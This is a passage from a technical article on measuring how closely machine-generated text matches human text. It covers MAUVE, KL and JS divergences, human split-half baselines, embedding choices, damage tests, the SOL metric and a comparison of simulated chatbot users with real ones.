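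The measures that compare collections do respond to repeated output. Suppose half of a generator's output matches human proportions, and the other half consists of copies of one text whose cluster holds 1 in 500 human texts. Forward KL is .68 and backward KL is 2.42, so the main difference between the histograms is the generator's surplus of one kind of text. If every output is a copy of that text, forward KL is infinite without smoothing, backward KL is ln 500, or 6.2, and JS is .686, close to its maximum of .693. Nearest-neighbour similarity ignores how often each text occurs, so it would hardly change for the generator that copies only half the time.

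Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, went further and built generators that had learned nothing. One, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then repeats the list, so every text it produces is identical. After one pass through the list, a language model can easily predict the repeats. The table compares Periodic-400 with real web text and some trained models, and gives readers' ratings on the Elo scale used in chess.

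| Generator | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | n/a | 1555 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | .004 | n/a |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | .307 | 1459 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | .896 | 1594 |
| ELF-M (diffusion) | 22.0 | 5.20 | .862 | 1628 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | .925 | 1511 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | .827 | 1406 |
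| SEDD (diffusion) | 110.0 | 5.62 | .780 | 1349 |

The word list looks better than almost every trained model when judged by generative perplexity and token entropy together, though Franca and Tong had not tuned it for this. Shorter lists had generative perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far below that of real text, with token entropies in the normal range. All four of their untrained generators scored .010 or below on MAUVE, and three of the four language models they used as judges ranked all four generators below every trained model.

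CoBit-M is a milder and more realistic case. It has the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models, but its texts, measured by Self-BLEU, overlap with one another about ten times as much as real web texts do. MAUVE ranks it last of the twelve trained models. The language-model judge that agreed best with human readers ranked it third, because its texts are decent individually.

### Whether MAUVE is wrong or readers want something else

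Su and Xu treat the conflict between MAUVE and human readers as a fault in MAUVE. Another explanation is that MAUVE measures how closely text resembles human writing, while readers judge which text they prefer.

The case for different goals starts from an observation in Franca and Tong that a collection's average score can never exceed the score of its best text. When a judge rates texts one at a time, a generator therefore does best by repeating the judge's favourite text. This holds for both human ratings and generative perplexity.

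Suppose readers rate the three kinds of chatbot message from the earlier example, giving detailed questions 8 out of 10, thanks 5 and terse commands 4. Messages from real people average .45 × 8 + .05 × 5 + .50 × 4 = 5.85. A simulator that sends only detailed questions averages 8, about 2 points higher than real people, but its forward KL is infinite because it never sends the other two kinds of message.

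Something like this may have happened in Franca and Tong's human study. Nine readers compared anonymous pairs of 35-word openings, and Franca and Tong kept 300 of the comparisons. The readers rated ELF-M and Plaid above real web text. ELF-M's 73-point lead implies that readers would choose it over the web text about 60 per cent of the time. Readers can rate a model's text above a perfect copy of human writing, although its MAUVE score can't be higher.

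With only several dozen comparisons per system, the lead over real text could be noise, and 35 words is too short to expose drifting or contradictions. Even so, the published scores suggest that generative perplexity matches the readers' ratings better than MAUVE does, with rank correlations of .66 and .39 over the twelve trained models. Generative perplexity scores texts one at a time, as the readers did, which makes it a better guide to their taste, even though it can't distinguish a good model from a word list.

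The difference between what MAUVE measures and what readers judge doesn't explain all of their disagreements. In the DUEL experiment, the text from all three rules scored terribly with both the judge and MAUVE, but the MAUVE scores were too close to the bottom of the scale to separate the rules. With mode collapse, MAUVE correctly detects a problem that people miss when they read texts one at a time.

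Contrastive search is harder to settle. Su and Xu's graders chose which text was more likely to come from a person, and they picked contrastive search two times in three. They were judging likeness to human text, so their choices shouldn't be dismissed as mere preference. But they could not see a coverage error by comparing two texts at a time.

Both contrastive search studies compared decoding rules only with each other, although their test sets contained the real continuation of every prompt. Having raters judge the real continuations too would help separate the explanations. If raters preferred contrastive search even to the real text, their preferences would clearly not measure human likeness, and a lower MAUVE score for contrastive search would be unsurprising. If they preferred the real text to everything else but still rated contrastive search well above DoubleExp, MAUVE's ranking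 would be much harder to defend.

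## Human text compared with more human text

Automatic scores, like human ratings, are easier to interpret when researchers also score real human text. They can do this by randomly splitting a collection of human texts into two halves and scoring one against the other. Both halves come from the same writers, so the true KL and JS are 0 and the true MAUVE is 1. The measured scores are worse than these values by an amount that depends on the number of texts and clusters. They are the human baseline, the best result to expect from a model.

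### Why two samples from the same people differ

Suppose each half has 5,000 texts and k-means has made 500 equally popular clusters. Each cluster should receive ten texts from each half on average. The counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about three, so a cluster might hold eight texts from one half and thirteen from the other. These differences don't cancel out across clusters, because KL and JS are zero only when both halves have the same share of their texts in every cluster.

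The size of the effect follows in three steps:

1. Let pᵢ be the true share of cluster i. In a sample of n texts, the observed share varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n.
2. The difference dᵢ between the shares in two independent samples averages zero and has twice that variance, 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n.
3. Dividing dᵢ² by pᵢ and summing over the k clusters gives an average of 2(k − 1)/n, because the true shares add up to 1.

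When differences are small, KL is about half of this sum and JS about an eighth of it, so

KL ≈ (k − 1)/n and JS ≈ (k − 1)/(4n)

These are the floors, the average scores for two samples from the same people. For 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, they are about .10 for KL divergence and .025 for Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the samples have different sizes n and m, 1/n + 1/m replaces 2/n in the sum, so enlarging only the human sample can at most halve the floor.

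With 500 texts and 500 clusters, the formulas give ten times as much, 1.00 for KL and .25 for JS. But they are accurate only with several texts per cluster, and here the average is one. If the clusters are equally likely, about 37 per cent of them are empty in each sample, so KL is infinite without smoothing. Adding half a text to each cluster brings KL down to about .45. Without smoothing, JS between two samples from the same people is about .29, which is over 40 per cent of its maximum.

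MAUVE has a ceiling instead of a floor. Let a = c(k − 1)/n, where c is the scaling constant, usually 5. The point on MAUVE's curve for mixture weight λ is then roughly (exp(−aλ²), exp(−a(1 − λ)²)), and the area under the curve is

MAUVE ≈ e^(−a) + √(πa/2) · e^(−a/2) · erf(√(a/2))

where erf is the error function, which most spreadsheets include. The table gives the results for several sizes.

| Texts in each sample | Clusters | KL | JS | MAUVE |
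|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | .10 | .025 | .967 |
| 5,000 | 50 | .01 | .002 | above .999 |
| 5,000 | 500 | .10 | .025 | .966 |
| 25,000 | 500 | .02 | .005 | .998 |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | .10 | .025 | .966 |

The formula agrees well with published scores. When Kornhardt and colleagues compared two separate sets of 5,000 real web texts, MAUVE was .970 in one experiment and .965 in another. The formula also converts a small JS into a MAUVE score, because a is 4c times JS. GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling had a JS of .029, which gives the published MAUVE of .955.

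A measured JS is roughly the true JS plus the floor, so for a good model the floor can be most of the score. About .025 of GPT-2 XL's .029 could be due to chance, which leaves .004. Small GPT-2 with nucleus sampling scored .044, which leaves .019. The XL model's distance from human text is therefore about two-thirds of the small model's in the published scores, but about a fifth after subtracting the floor. These figures are rough because smoothing lowers the floor to about .023, and because the GPT-2 texts continued the same prompts as the human texts, which probably made their counts agree better than those of independent samples. Subtracting the same floor from every score doesn't change how the systems rank.

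### One cluster for every ten texts

The usual rule sets k to a tenth of the number of texts in each collection, which gives 500 clusters for 5,000 texts. Under this rule, k/n, the floors and the ceiling stay the same at every sample size (see the table rows with one cluster per ten texts), but a model's score still changes.

Kornhardt and colleagues tested how the number of texts and clusters affects MAUVE on LM1B, a benchmark of a billion words of English. They used 500 to 25,000 texts per side and 50 to 2,500 clusters. When they compared two separate sets of real text, MAUVE was stable under the k = n/10 rule (one cluster for every ten texts per side), but it rose towards 1 if they fixed the number of clusters and added texts. When they compared real text with the output of a diffusion language model under the same rule, MAUVE kept falling as they added texts and had not settled at 5,000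 texts.

Chance can't explain the fall, because the rule keeps the floor constant. The score probably falls because a larger sample comes with more clusters, which show differences that fewer clusters had hidden. Two samples of human text have no such differences, so their score doesn't change.

The same model can therefore get a higher MAUVE score with 1,000 texts and 100 clusters than with 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, although both tests follow the rule of one cluster for every 10 texts. Fixing the number of clusters doesn't solve the problem, because the noise then shrinks as the sample grows, which raises the score. Two MAUVE scores are comparable only if they use the same number of texts, number of clusters, embeddings and scaling constant c.

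Measures that don't use clusters also give a nonzero difference between two sets of human text. The score from SOL, the alternative that Kornhardt and colleagues propose, settles as the sample grows, but two sets of 5,000 real web texts still scored 2.07, where 0 means identical. Text from the best language model in the same test scored 18.97. Nearest-neighbour similarity also depends on sample size, because adding machine texts can raise it but never lower it.

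### How many clusters the theory recommends

Pillutla and colleagues proved bounds on these errors in their journal paper, extending a 2021 conference paper led by Lang Liu, who is also joint first author of the journal paper. The bounds apply to the averaged score from the GPT-2 study, which runs from 0 to 1, and not to MAUVE itself. The error has two sources:

- Sampling error arises because researchers estimate the cluster shares from n texts. It is at most of the order of (√(k/n) + k/n) · ln n, so it grows with the number of clusters.
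- Clustering error arises because k clusters hide some of the difference between the distributions. It can be as small as the order of 1/k, so it shrinks with the number of clusters.

Too few texts therefore make a model look worse than it is, and too few clusters make it look better. Pillutla and colleagues attribute both observations to a 2020 paper by Djolonga and colleagues.

Ignoring the logarithm, the two errors are equal when √(k/n) = 1/k, so k = n^(1/3). For 5,000 texts, that is about 17 clusters, far fewer than the usual 500.

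This isn't a good reason to switch to 17 clusters. The 1/k term assumes the ideal grouping of texts described earlier, which k-means doesn't produce. The bound is also very loose. For 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, the sampling term is about 3.5 before multiplying by an unspecified constant, but the score can't exceed 1. The bound therefore shows how the error depends on k and n, but not how large it is.

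Pillutla and colleagues also show that the sampling error depends much less on k when a few clusters hold most of the texts. If the clusters' shares are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, √(k/n) becomes roughly ln k/√n, which is .09 instead of .32 for the usual settings. They argue that this justifies using many clusters on real data. But such shares would put about 60 per cent of all texts in the largest cluster. K-means probably spreads texts more evenly than that, so the sampling error likely lies between .09 and .32.

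The theory doesn't settle the choice of k, so researchers need to measure the human baseline with the settings they actually use.

### Counsellors' replies compared with other counsellors' replies

Counselling services can't publish their conversations with clients. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) describes a public substitute of 86 e-mail conversations in German. Two experienced counsellors wrote 50 of them, and 34 counsellors produced the other 36 by corresponding with students who played clients. The team also had 124 real conversations, which it kept private and used only for comparison.

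To test whether the substitute was useful as training data, the researchers fine-tuned a Mistral language model on the counsellors' messages in it. The tuned model and the original model each wrote a reply at all 325 points where the real counsellors had replied. The researchers then split the real conversations randomly into two halves of 62, with about 162 replies in each. They compared the counsellors' replies in one half with the replies in the other half by the counsellors, the tuned model or the original model. They used 25 clusters and repeated the process over 50 random splits.

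| Counsellors' replies compared with | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Counsellors' replies in the other half | .818 ± .074 |
| Tuned model's replies in the other half | .742 ± .092 |
| Original model's replies in the other half | .214 ± .056 |

A score of .742 would be poor in the GPT-2 study, where several systems scored above .9. Here it is about one standard deviation below the human baseline, whereas the original model's replies are far from what the counsellors wrote.

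The team also compared all 325 human replies with all 325 replies from each model. The tuned model scored .907 and the original .254. Steigerwald and colleagues warn that the .907 is not comparable with the human baseline of .818, which used half as many replies. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the tuned model's replies are more human than the counsellors' own. In the full comparison, the human and model replies also answer the same client e-mails, an overlap that the split-half comparisons avoid.

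The formula for the ceiling gives .93 for 162 texts and 25 clusters, well above the measured baseline of .818, which is what it gives for about 90 independent replies. The main reason for the gap is probably that the replies are not independent, because a real conversation contains 2.6 of them on average, usually from one counsellor to one client. The team was therefore right to split the data by conversation. Splitting by reply would have put messages from the same conversation on both sides and artificially raised the baseline.

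The baseline's wide spread is also expected with so few clusters. The sum used to calculate the floor follows a chi-squared distribution, whose relative standard deviation is √(2/(k − 1)). This is 6 per cent for 500 clusters and 29 per cent for 25, so a single random split of a small dataset is an unreliable baseline.

A score near the human baseline doesn't mean that the individual replies are as good as a counsellor's. Another language model compared pairs of replies to the same e-mail, with their sources hidden, and chose the counsellor's over the tuned model's 68 per cent of the time.

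### A human baseline of the wrong size

Steigerwald and colleagues also measured the JS floor directly. They used classifiers to label each passage of the e-mails with a counselling technique or a client emotion, then compared how often each label occurred in random halves of the real conversations, using 1,000 splits. The average JS between halves (in base 2) was .0013 with seven emotion labels and .0057 with 28, or 4.4 times as much. The formula gives almost the same ratio, 4.5, because k − 1 rises from 6 to 27.

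The team then compared the 86 substitute conversations with the 124 real ones. For the nine kinds of counselling technique, the JS divergence between the two sets was .0035. When the team split the real conversations in half, the divergence between the halves averaged .0016 and was below .0035 in 96 per cent of the splits, so the substitute conversations looked only slightly outside the range of chance.

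But halves of 62 conversations are noisier than samples of 86 and 124. At those sizes, the floor should be about 39 per cent lower by the formula for unequal samples. When the team drew samples of those sizes from the real conversations, the average fell from .0016 to .0009, and 95 per cent of the results were below .0020. The substitute's .0035 is clearly above that range, although the difference is small. A human baseline can therefore make a real difference look like noise if its samples are too small.

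### When two real corpora are far apart

A random split of one set of human texts gives the most favourable human baseline, because both halves share the same writers, subjects and period. Human texts from different sources can get much worse scores.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation*, studied how patients behave when they consult doctors online. They computed MAUVE for six other collections of Chinese medical dialogues, using 5,000 real consultations from a telemedicine platform as the reference.

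| Corpus | Type | Dialogues | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiabetesCare | Real, online | 3,480 | .852 |
| DISC-Med-SFT | Simulated, online | 5,000 | .494 |
| PsychDialog | Real, online | 3,050 | .395 |
| CTDD | Real, online | 100 | .322 |
| MidMed | Simulated, online | 5,000 | .054 |
| MDD-5k | Simulated, offline | 4,630 | .005 |

The real online corpora average .523, the simulated online ones average .274, and the one simulated corpus of in-person consultations scores .005. Lu and colleagues conclude that real web consultations have "strong distributional cohesion". The individual scores support this only weakly, because DISC-Med-SFT, a simulated corpus, scores higher than two of the three real ones, and the average for the real corpora would fall to .359 without DiabetesCare.

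Several things could explain the low scores of the real corpora. PsychDialog consists of psychological counselling, which differs in subject matter from a general medical platform. CTDD has only 100 dialogues. If each dialogue counts as one text, then with 500 clusters at least 400 would contain no CTDD text, however closely the dialogues resembled the reference. Lu and colleagues don't state the number of clusters or the embedding model, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from sample size. They describe DISC-Med-SFT as a set of reconstructed consultations, which may have kept some features of real ones.

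Another of their measures separates the real and simulated corpora more clearly. They had a small language model predict each patient message from the conversation so far and recorded how many bits per byte it needed, with more bits meaning a less predictable patient. The model needed between 1.373 and 1.466 bits for the real online corpora, including the reference, and between 0.761 and 1.272 for the simulated ones. The figure for DISC-Med-SFT was only 1.035, so its dialogues may resemble the real ones as a collection even though its patients are much easier to predict.

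Message length alone can separate human texts from one another. Steigerwald and colleagues divided the real counselling e-mails at their median length, and the short ones scored .060 against the long ones, compared with .940 for a random split. How people produce the texts also matters. Against the real e-mails, the conversations written by the two counsellors scored .654, and those with students playing clients scored .195. Matching the real e-mails to the role-played conversations in length left the role-play score almost unchanged, at .196.

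These results show that a simulator's score of .5 means almost nothing on its own. In the GPT-2 study, where a perfect model would score about .97, .5 falls between the scores of the two worst sampling settings. Among the counsellors' replies, where the human baseline is .818, it falls between the scores of the original model and the tuned one. Among the medical corpora, it is higher than the scores of two collections of real patients.

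The right baseline depends on whom the simulator should imitate. If it should behave like the users of one service, the baseline should be a random split of that service's users, with the same n, k and embeddings and with each person's messages kept on one side of the split. Mehri and colleagues compare real chatbot users with other real chatbot users as a baseline. If the simulator should represent patients in general, the developer also needs real corpora from several independent sources. A simulator that scores .5 against one of these corpora could be as close to it as the others are, but its score might change a great deal with a different reference corpus.

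## Damaged text and different embedding models

The choice of embedding model can change a MAUVE score as much as the choice of reference texts. K-means clusters the embeddings, so a change that hardly alters a text's embedding hardly alters any score computed from the clusters. Researchers have tested what the embeddings capture by damaging human texts in known ways and checking whether the score falls.

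### One vector for a whole text

A language model such as GPT-2 produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in a text, but k-means needs one vector per text. The last-token method, MAUVE's default, keeps only the final token's vector. Each GPT-2 vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the final vector can reflect the whole text. Mean pooling instead averages the vectors of all the tokens.

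Suppose each token's vector is a single number. One text has the values 2, 4, 6 and another has 0, 6, 6. Both end in 6 and average 4, so using either the last value or the average gives the two texts the same embedding.

Exact ties like this are very unlikely with real vectors, which have a thousand numbers or more. Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that models like GPT-2 almost always give different texts different final vectors, so in principle the last token's vector identifies the whole text. But k-means groups texts by distance, so a change that barely moves the vector rarely moves the text to another cluster.

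### Ten damaged tokens

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. They kept half as the reference and damaged ten consecutive tokens, about 4 per cent of the text, in each of the rest. They either replaced the ten tokens with random ones or shuffled them, at the start, middle or end of the paragraph. They then computed MAUVE with embeddings from GPT-2 Large and from RoBERTa Large, which is trained to fill in blanked-out words.

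| Damage | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | .961 | .969 |
| Random tokens at the start | .949 | .037 |
| Random tokens in the middle | .898 | .100 |
| Random tokens at the end | .005 | .036 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | .916 | .342 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | .943 | .603 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | .020 | .242 |

With GPT-2 embeddings, ten random tokens at the start of each text lower the score by only .012. Ten random tokens at the end lower it to .005, almost the minimum, although the other 96 per cent of each text is unchanged human writing. With RoBERTa embeddings, the score drops sharply wherever the damage is.

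He et al. looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that computes each token's vector as a weighted combination of information from other tokens. GPT-2 Large puts a lot of weight on the first token and most of the rest on recent tokens, so its final vector mostly describes the end of the text. RoBERTa Large, by contrast, puts heavy weight on particular tokens wherever they are.

He and colleagues swapped random pairs of sentences, leaving the last sentence in place. MAUVE did not fall steadily with the number of swaps under GPT-2 or RoBERTa embeddings, but it did with embeddings from ELECTRA, a model trained to detect which words in a text another model has replaced. Of the three, ELECTRA embeddings also gave the best agreement with human ratings.

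With ELECTRA embeddings, MAUVE drops so sharply when articles or prepositions are missing that He and colleagues think the score needs recalibrating. In the earlier test by Pimentel and colleagues, missing articles barely affected the clusters of GPT-2 XL embeddings. Whether a score detects such damage probably depends more on the embedding than on the clustering.

### Mean pooling and the edge of the scale

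In 2026 Kornhardt and colleagues confirmed that MAUVE with last-token vectors barely changes when random tokens replace the beginning of a text. They found that mean pooling, which weights every token equally, fixes this but causes a different problem.

They damaged web texts in two ways. In one test they inserted the same short marker, a bracketed code that some models use to open a text, at random points between words. In the other they shuffled some of the words. The percentages below give the number of insertions or shuffled words relative to the length of the text.

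| Damage | Markers, last token | Markers, mean pooling | Shuffling, last token | Shuffling, mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .970 | .973 | .970 | .973 |
| 1% | .937 | .959 | .970 | .971 |
| 5% | .789 | .471 | .953 | .960 |
| 10% | .656 | .062 | .842 | .824 |
| 20% | .456 | .018 | .356 | .121 |
| 50% | .198 | .013 | .035 | .019 |
| 100% | .055 | .012 | .018 | .016 |

With mean pooling, one marker for every ten words lowers MAUVE to .062. One marker per word lowers it only to .012, so the score differs little between lightly and heavily damaged text. The last-token score falls more gradually.

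The same marker pushes every damaged text's average in the same direction. Averages over a few hundred tokens probably differ little from one text to the next, so a modest push is enough to separate the damaged collection from the undamaged one. K-means then puts the two collections in different clusters. The histograms depend on which cluster each text is in but not on how far apart the clusters are, so pushing the collections further apart doesn't change the histograms.

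The last-token method loses most of the information when the model computes the vector, because early errors have little influence on the vector. With mean pooling, the vector keeps changing as the damage grows, and the information is lost when k-means replaces the vector with a cluster number.

Clustering also makes the last-token problem worse. Kornhardt and colleagues repeated the ten-token test with a distance that compares GPT-2's final vectors directly, without clusters. The distance was .97 for undamaged text, and random tokens raised it to 2.55 when placed at the start, 3.75 in the middle and 23.92 at the end. Early damage therefore affects the final vector, though it raises the distance only about a fifteenth as much as late damage. In the test by He and colleagues, which used clusters, the effect of early damage almost disappeared.

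The mean-pooled score is more accurate here than the last-token score of .656, which is far too high. People almost never write a text with a stray code every ten words, so the damaged and undamaged collections hardly overlap, and the true MAUVE between them is close to its minimum. But a developer choosing between two imperfect systems needs a score that falls in proportion to the damage, and an exact MAUVE would be near its minimum for both.

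### Embedding models that cut the text short

Some embedding models ignore any text beyond a fixed number of tokens. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, a paper on generating synthetic text under differential privacy, criticise earlier work in their field for overlooking this. Of five embedding models used in one earlier study, they report that one stops by default after 75 tokens, one after 128 and three after 256. Their own clinical notes average about 450 tokens, so the first of these models would embed only the opening sixth of a typical note. A generator could then begin well and lapse into gibberish without lowering its score, which is the reverse of the problem with GPT-2's final token. Hu and colleagues instead used embedding models trained on scientific and medical writing, with a limit of 512 tokens.

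Hu and colleagues also scored one synthetic dataset with several embedding models. Two older, much smaller models gave it a higher MAUVE than Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They conclude that weak embedding models inflate the score. Part of the difference may come from length limits, since the two older models truncate text at 75 and 256 tokens by default.

The word "inflate" is justified because, apart from sampling noise, clustering can only raise MAUVE above its true value. The lowest of several scores for the same data is therefore the most accurate. Ruling out noise as the cause of a low score requires a human baseline for each embedding model.

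Using fewer clusters also raises the score, as Hu and colleagues point out. In their comparison, they used 500 clusters for most methods but 200 for a rival method that had produced only 2,000 texts. This probably favoured the rival method, but it still scored below .05 on the clinical notes.

### Why rankings can survive a change of embedding

The 2021 MAUVE paper seems to show the opposite. Pillutla and colleagues computed MAUVE for GPT-2 of all sizes and decoding rules, using both GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of .993. (The .962 mentioned earlier comes from another of their comparisons.) Changing the number of clusters from the usual 500 to between 100 and 5,000 also left the ranking almost unchanged, with correlations of at least .99. So did two other ways of dividing up the embeddings.

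If the comparison covered the 12 combinations of four model sizes and three decoding rules, .993 is what a single swap of neighbours produces:

ρ = 1 − 6 · 2 / (12 · 143) = .993

The swap may well be the one described earlier, between the small and medium models under ancestral sampling.

The scores can change considerably without affecting a rank correlation. Pillutla and colleagues note that RoBERTa embeddings penalised small models more heavily, and greedy decoding less heavily, than GPT-2 embeddings did. The ranking also depends partly on very large gaps, such as the one between greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, which almost any embedding will detect.

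The faults of these systems also appear throughout the text. A small model writes worse than a large one from start to finish, so the ending is a fair sample of the rest, and a score that mostly reflects endings will rank the systems correctly. The damage tests put the error in one place, so the ending no longer represents the whole text.

Real systems can also have faults in one place. Kornhardt and colleagues found an example in DUO, a diffusion language model that removes its remaining noise in a final step, either by sampling tokens or by always taking the most probable one. MAUVE was .836 with sampling and .492 with the most probable token. When DUO took the most probable token, the final tokens of its texts were about as varied as a choice among 150 equally likely tokens, compared with about 710 in real web text. In the middle of the texts, the figures were much closer, at about 550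 for DUO and 720 for web text.

The team then reweighted the texts so that each final token was as frequent as in real text. The wording stayed the same, but the lower score rose from .492 to .591 and the higher one only from .836 to .843. The frequency of the final token therefore explains about a quarter of the gap between the two scores.

A second example is ELF, another diffusion model. When Kornhardt and colleagues removed the last eight tokens from every generated and real text, the MAUVE gap between the medium and large versions shrank from .168 to .024, which is small enough to be mostly noise. The cut reduced the share of the large model's texts ending in a full stop from 54 per cent to 3 per cent. A developer who relied on the original scores would have preferred one version largely because of how the texts ended.

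### SOL, which keeps every token

Kornhardt and colleagues designed SOL (short for sliced optimal transport for language) to avoid both losses. It keeps the vectors of all the tokens and uses no clusters. The calculation has five steps:

1. A fixed language model turns each text into a cloud of points, one for each token.
2. The program draws a random direction and records how far along it each point lies. Each text is now a list of numbers, which the program sorts from lowest to highest.
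3. It draws a random set of weights, multiplies the sorted numbers by them and takes the average, which leaves one number per text. To handle texts of different lengths, it first condenses each sorted list into 64 values.
4. It sorts the human texts' numbers and the machine texts' numbers, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on, and averages the squared differences. On a line, this pairing gives the optimal transport between the two sets.
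5. It repeats this for 1,024 directions combined with 1,024 sets of weights, averages the results, multiplies by the number of dimensions and takes the square root.

Step 3 separates the two texts to which the other methods gave the same value. With equal weights, which is the same as mean pooling, the values 2, 4, 6 and 0, 6, 6 both give 4. With weights of 1, 0 and −1, the first gives (2 − 6)/3 = −1.33 and the second gives (0 − 6)/3 = −2.

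Two identical collections score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference. Sorting discards the order of the tokens, but each token's vector depends on its context, so shuffling the words still changes the vectors. SOL rose steadily with damage in both the marker test and the shuffling test, while mean-pooled MAUVE got stuck at one end of its scale.

Much of the improvement comes from dropping the clusters. Kornhardt and colleagues compared SOL with a simpler version that also has no clusters and uses only each text's average vector. They divided each score by the score between two undamaged samples. Shuffling some of the words gave a ratio of 10.7 for the simpler version and 15.8 for SOL, while reordering sentences gave 2.1 and 2.6. SOL responded more strongly to nine of the ten kinds of damage, but the simpler version detected all ten.

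SOL still depends on the model that supplies the vectors. In a model that works from left to right, an early error changes the vector of every later token, whereas an error in the last few tokens changes only those few. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the tokens within the first or last 5 per cent of each text:

| Embedding model | SOL, undamaged | SOL, damage at the start | SOL, damage at the end |
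|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | .224 | .340 | .226 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) | .870 | 2.048 | .913 |
| Dream (7 billion parameters) | 2.493 | 4.496 | 4.621 |

With GPT-2 vectors, SOL barely registers errors at the end of a text, which is the opposite of MAUVE's weakness. With vectors from Dream, a diffusion model in which every token's vector can depend on the whole text, SOL responds about equally to both kinds of damage. Kornhardt and colleagues recommend Dream for this reason, although it took 376 seconds to process the texts on their hardware, compared with 71 for GPT-2 Large, and needs eight times as many random directions and sets of weights.

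They tried a simpler fix with OLMo, feeding in each text twice and keeping only the vectors from the second copy. This reversed the imbalance, so that damage at the end now raised the score by 118 per cent and damage at the start by 59 per cent. SOL also began to favour text generated at a sampling temperature of 1.3, which is more random than the usual optimum of about 1.

Models built for search and text similarity did worse at detecting damage. Shuffling 1 per cent of the words raised the squared SOL score by 46 per cent with GPT-2 Large but by only 2 to 6 per cent with three such models. With vectors from a fourth model, NeoBERT, SOL fell by 6 per cent when inserted markers increased from 20 to 50 per cent, which would mean the more damaged text was closer to human writing.

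A SOL score is hard to interpret without knowing which embedding model was used. Two samples of real web text scored .20 with GPT-2 Large, .78 with OLMo and 2.07 with Dream. The choice of embedding model can also change how systems rank. LDDM-U, a diffusion model, was closer to real text than a left-to-right model with GPT-2 Large or OLMo embeddings, but further from it with Dream embeddings (24.2 against 22.2).

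The evidence that SOL is insensitive to final tokens is also somewhat unclear. Kornhardt and colleagues write that reweighting DUO's texts by their last token changed SOL by less than 0.3 per cent, but the scores in their table rise by 4 and 6 per cent. These increases are still much smaller than the 20 per cent change in MAUVE for the texts that used the most probable token.

Like MAUVE and JS, SOL doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Kornhardt and colleagues used a reference collection of news articles, half about world affairs and half about sport. SOL rose steadily both when they removed the sports articles from the collection under test (a coverage error) and when they added articles on business and science (an invention error).

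## Twenty-four simulated users compared with real chatbot users

In May 2026 Mehri and colleagues computed all five measures on the same conversations, which shows where the measures agree and where they rank the same systems in opposite orders. They had 24 language models play chatbot users. Seven were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 15 were open models, and two were specially trained to imitate people.

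### Describing behaviour before clustering it

The real conversations came from WildChat. In 5,000 of them people wanted working code, and in the other 5,000 they wanted a piece of writing. Each simulator received the goal of one real conversation at a time and talked to the same assistant, Qwen3.5-122B. The untrained simulators were instructed in their prompt that users make typos, tend to be lazy, and should reveal what they want over several messages.

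A language model then read each conversation, real or simulated, and described the user's behaviour on six facets:

- Requests: how fully the user specifies what they want, and how they break it into steps.
- Responses: how they react to the assistant's answers.
- Context: what background they give, and when.
- Communication style: tone, length, formatting and politeness.
- DAMSL dialogue acts: a sentence on what each message does in the conversation, using the categories of an annotation scheme from the 1990s.
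- SGD dialogue acts: one or more labels for each message from a list of twelve, such as "request", "inform", "thank" and "goodbye".

In the prompts for the facets, Mehri and colleagues told the model to avoid words tied to the subject, so that "Python" would become something like "the target artifact". They joined the six descriptions of each conversation into one text, embedded it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and grouped the embeddings into 500 clusters.

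For a human baseline, Mehri and colleagues paired each real conversation with one by a different person who had a similar goal, then scored the second set against the first. However, the real users were all talking to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The researchers acknowledge that some of the measured gap may therefore come from the assistant.

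### The scores on coding

The table shows the baseline and six of the simulators. For each simulator, Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real users' embeddings from simulated ones. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy, which would be 50 per cent if it were guessing.

| Compared with real users | Forward KL | Backward KL | JS | MAUVE | NN | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
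| Other real users | .025 | .025 | .028 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .260 | .256 | .246 | .226 | .870 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | .261 | .265 | .248 | .223 | .872 | 94.7% |
| humanlm-opinion | .268 | .257 | .247 | .225 | .867 | 96.6% |
| UserLM-8b | .328 | .388 | .349 | .093 | .867 | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | .363 | .388 | .364 | .082 | .864 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .584 | .591 | .608 | .009 | .824 | 99.3% |

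Even the best simulators have a JS divergence almost nine times the baseline. Mehri and colleagues don't report a baseline MAUVE for the joined descriptions, but the baseline JS of .028 corresponds to a MAUVE of about .96, compared with .226 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

JS and MAUVE rank all 24 simulators in the same order on coding, which agrees with what Pimentel and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two KL divergences and NN similarity give mostly the same order.

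All the simulators did worse on writing, where JS ran from .411 to .660. Only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved steadily with size. In the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion one on coding (.423 to .469). A small side experiment on writing suggests that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at simulating users. Qwen3.5-4B scored a JS of .609, and the same model before that training scored .557. This is one pair of models on one task, so it isn't strong evidence.

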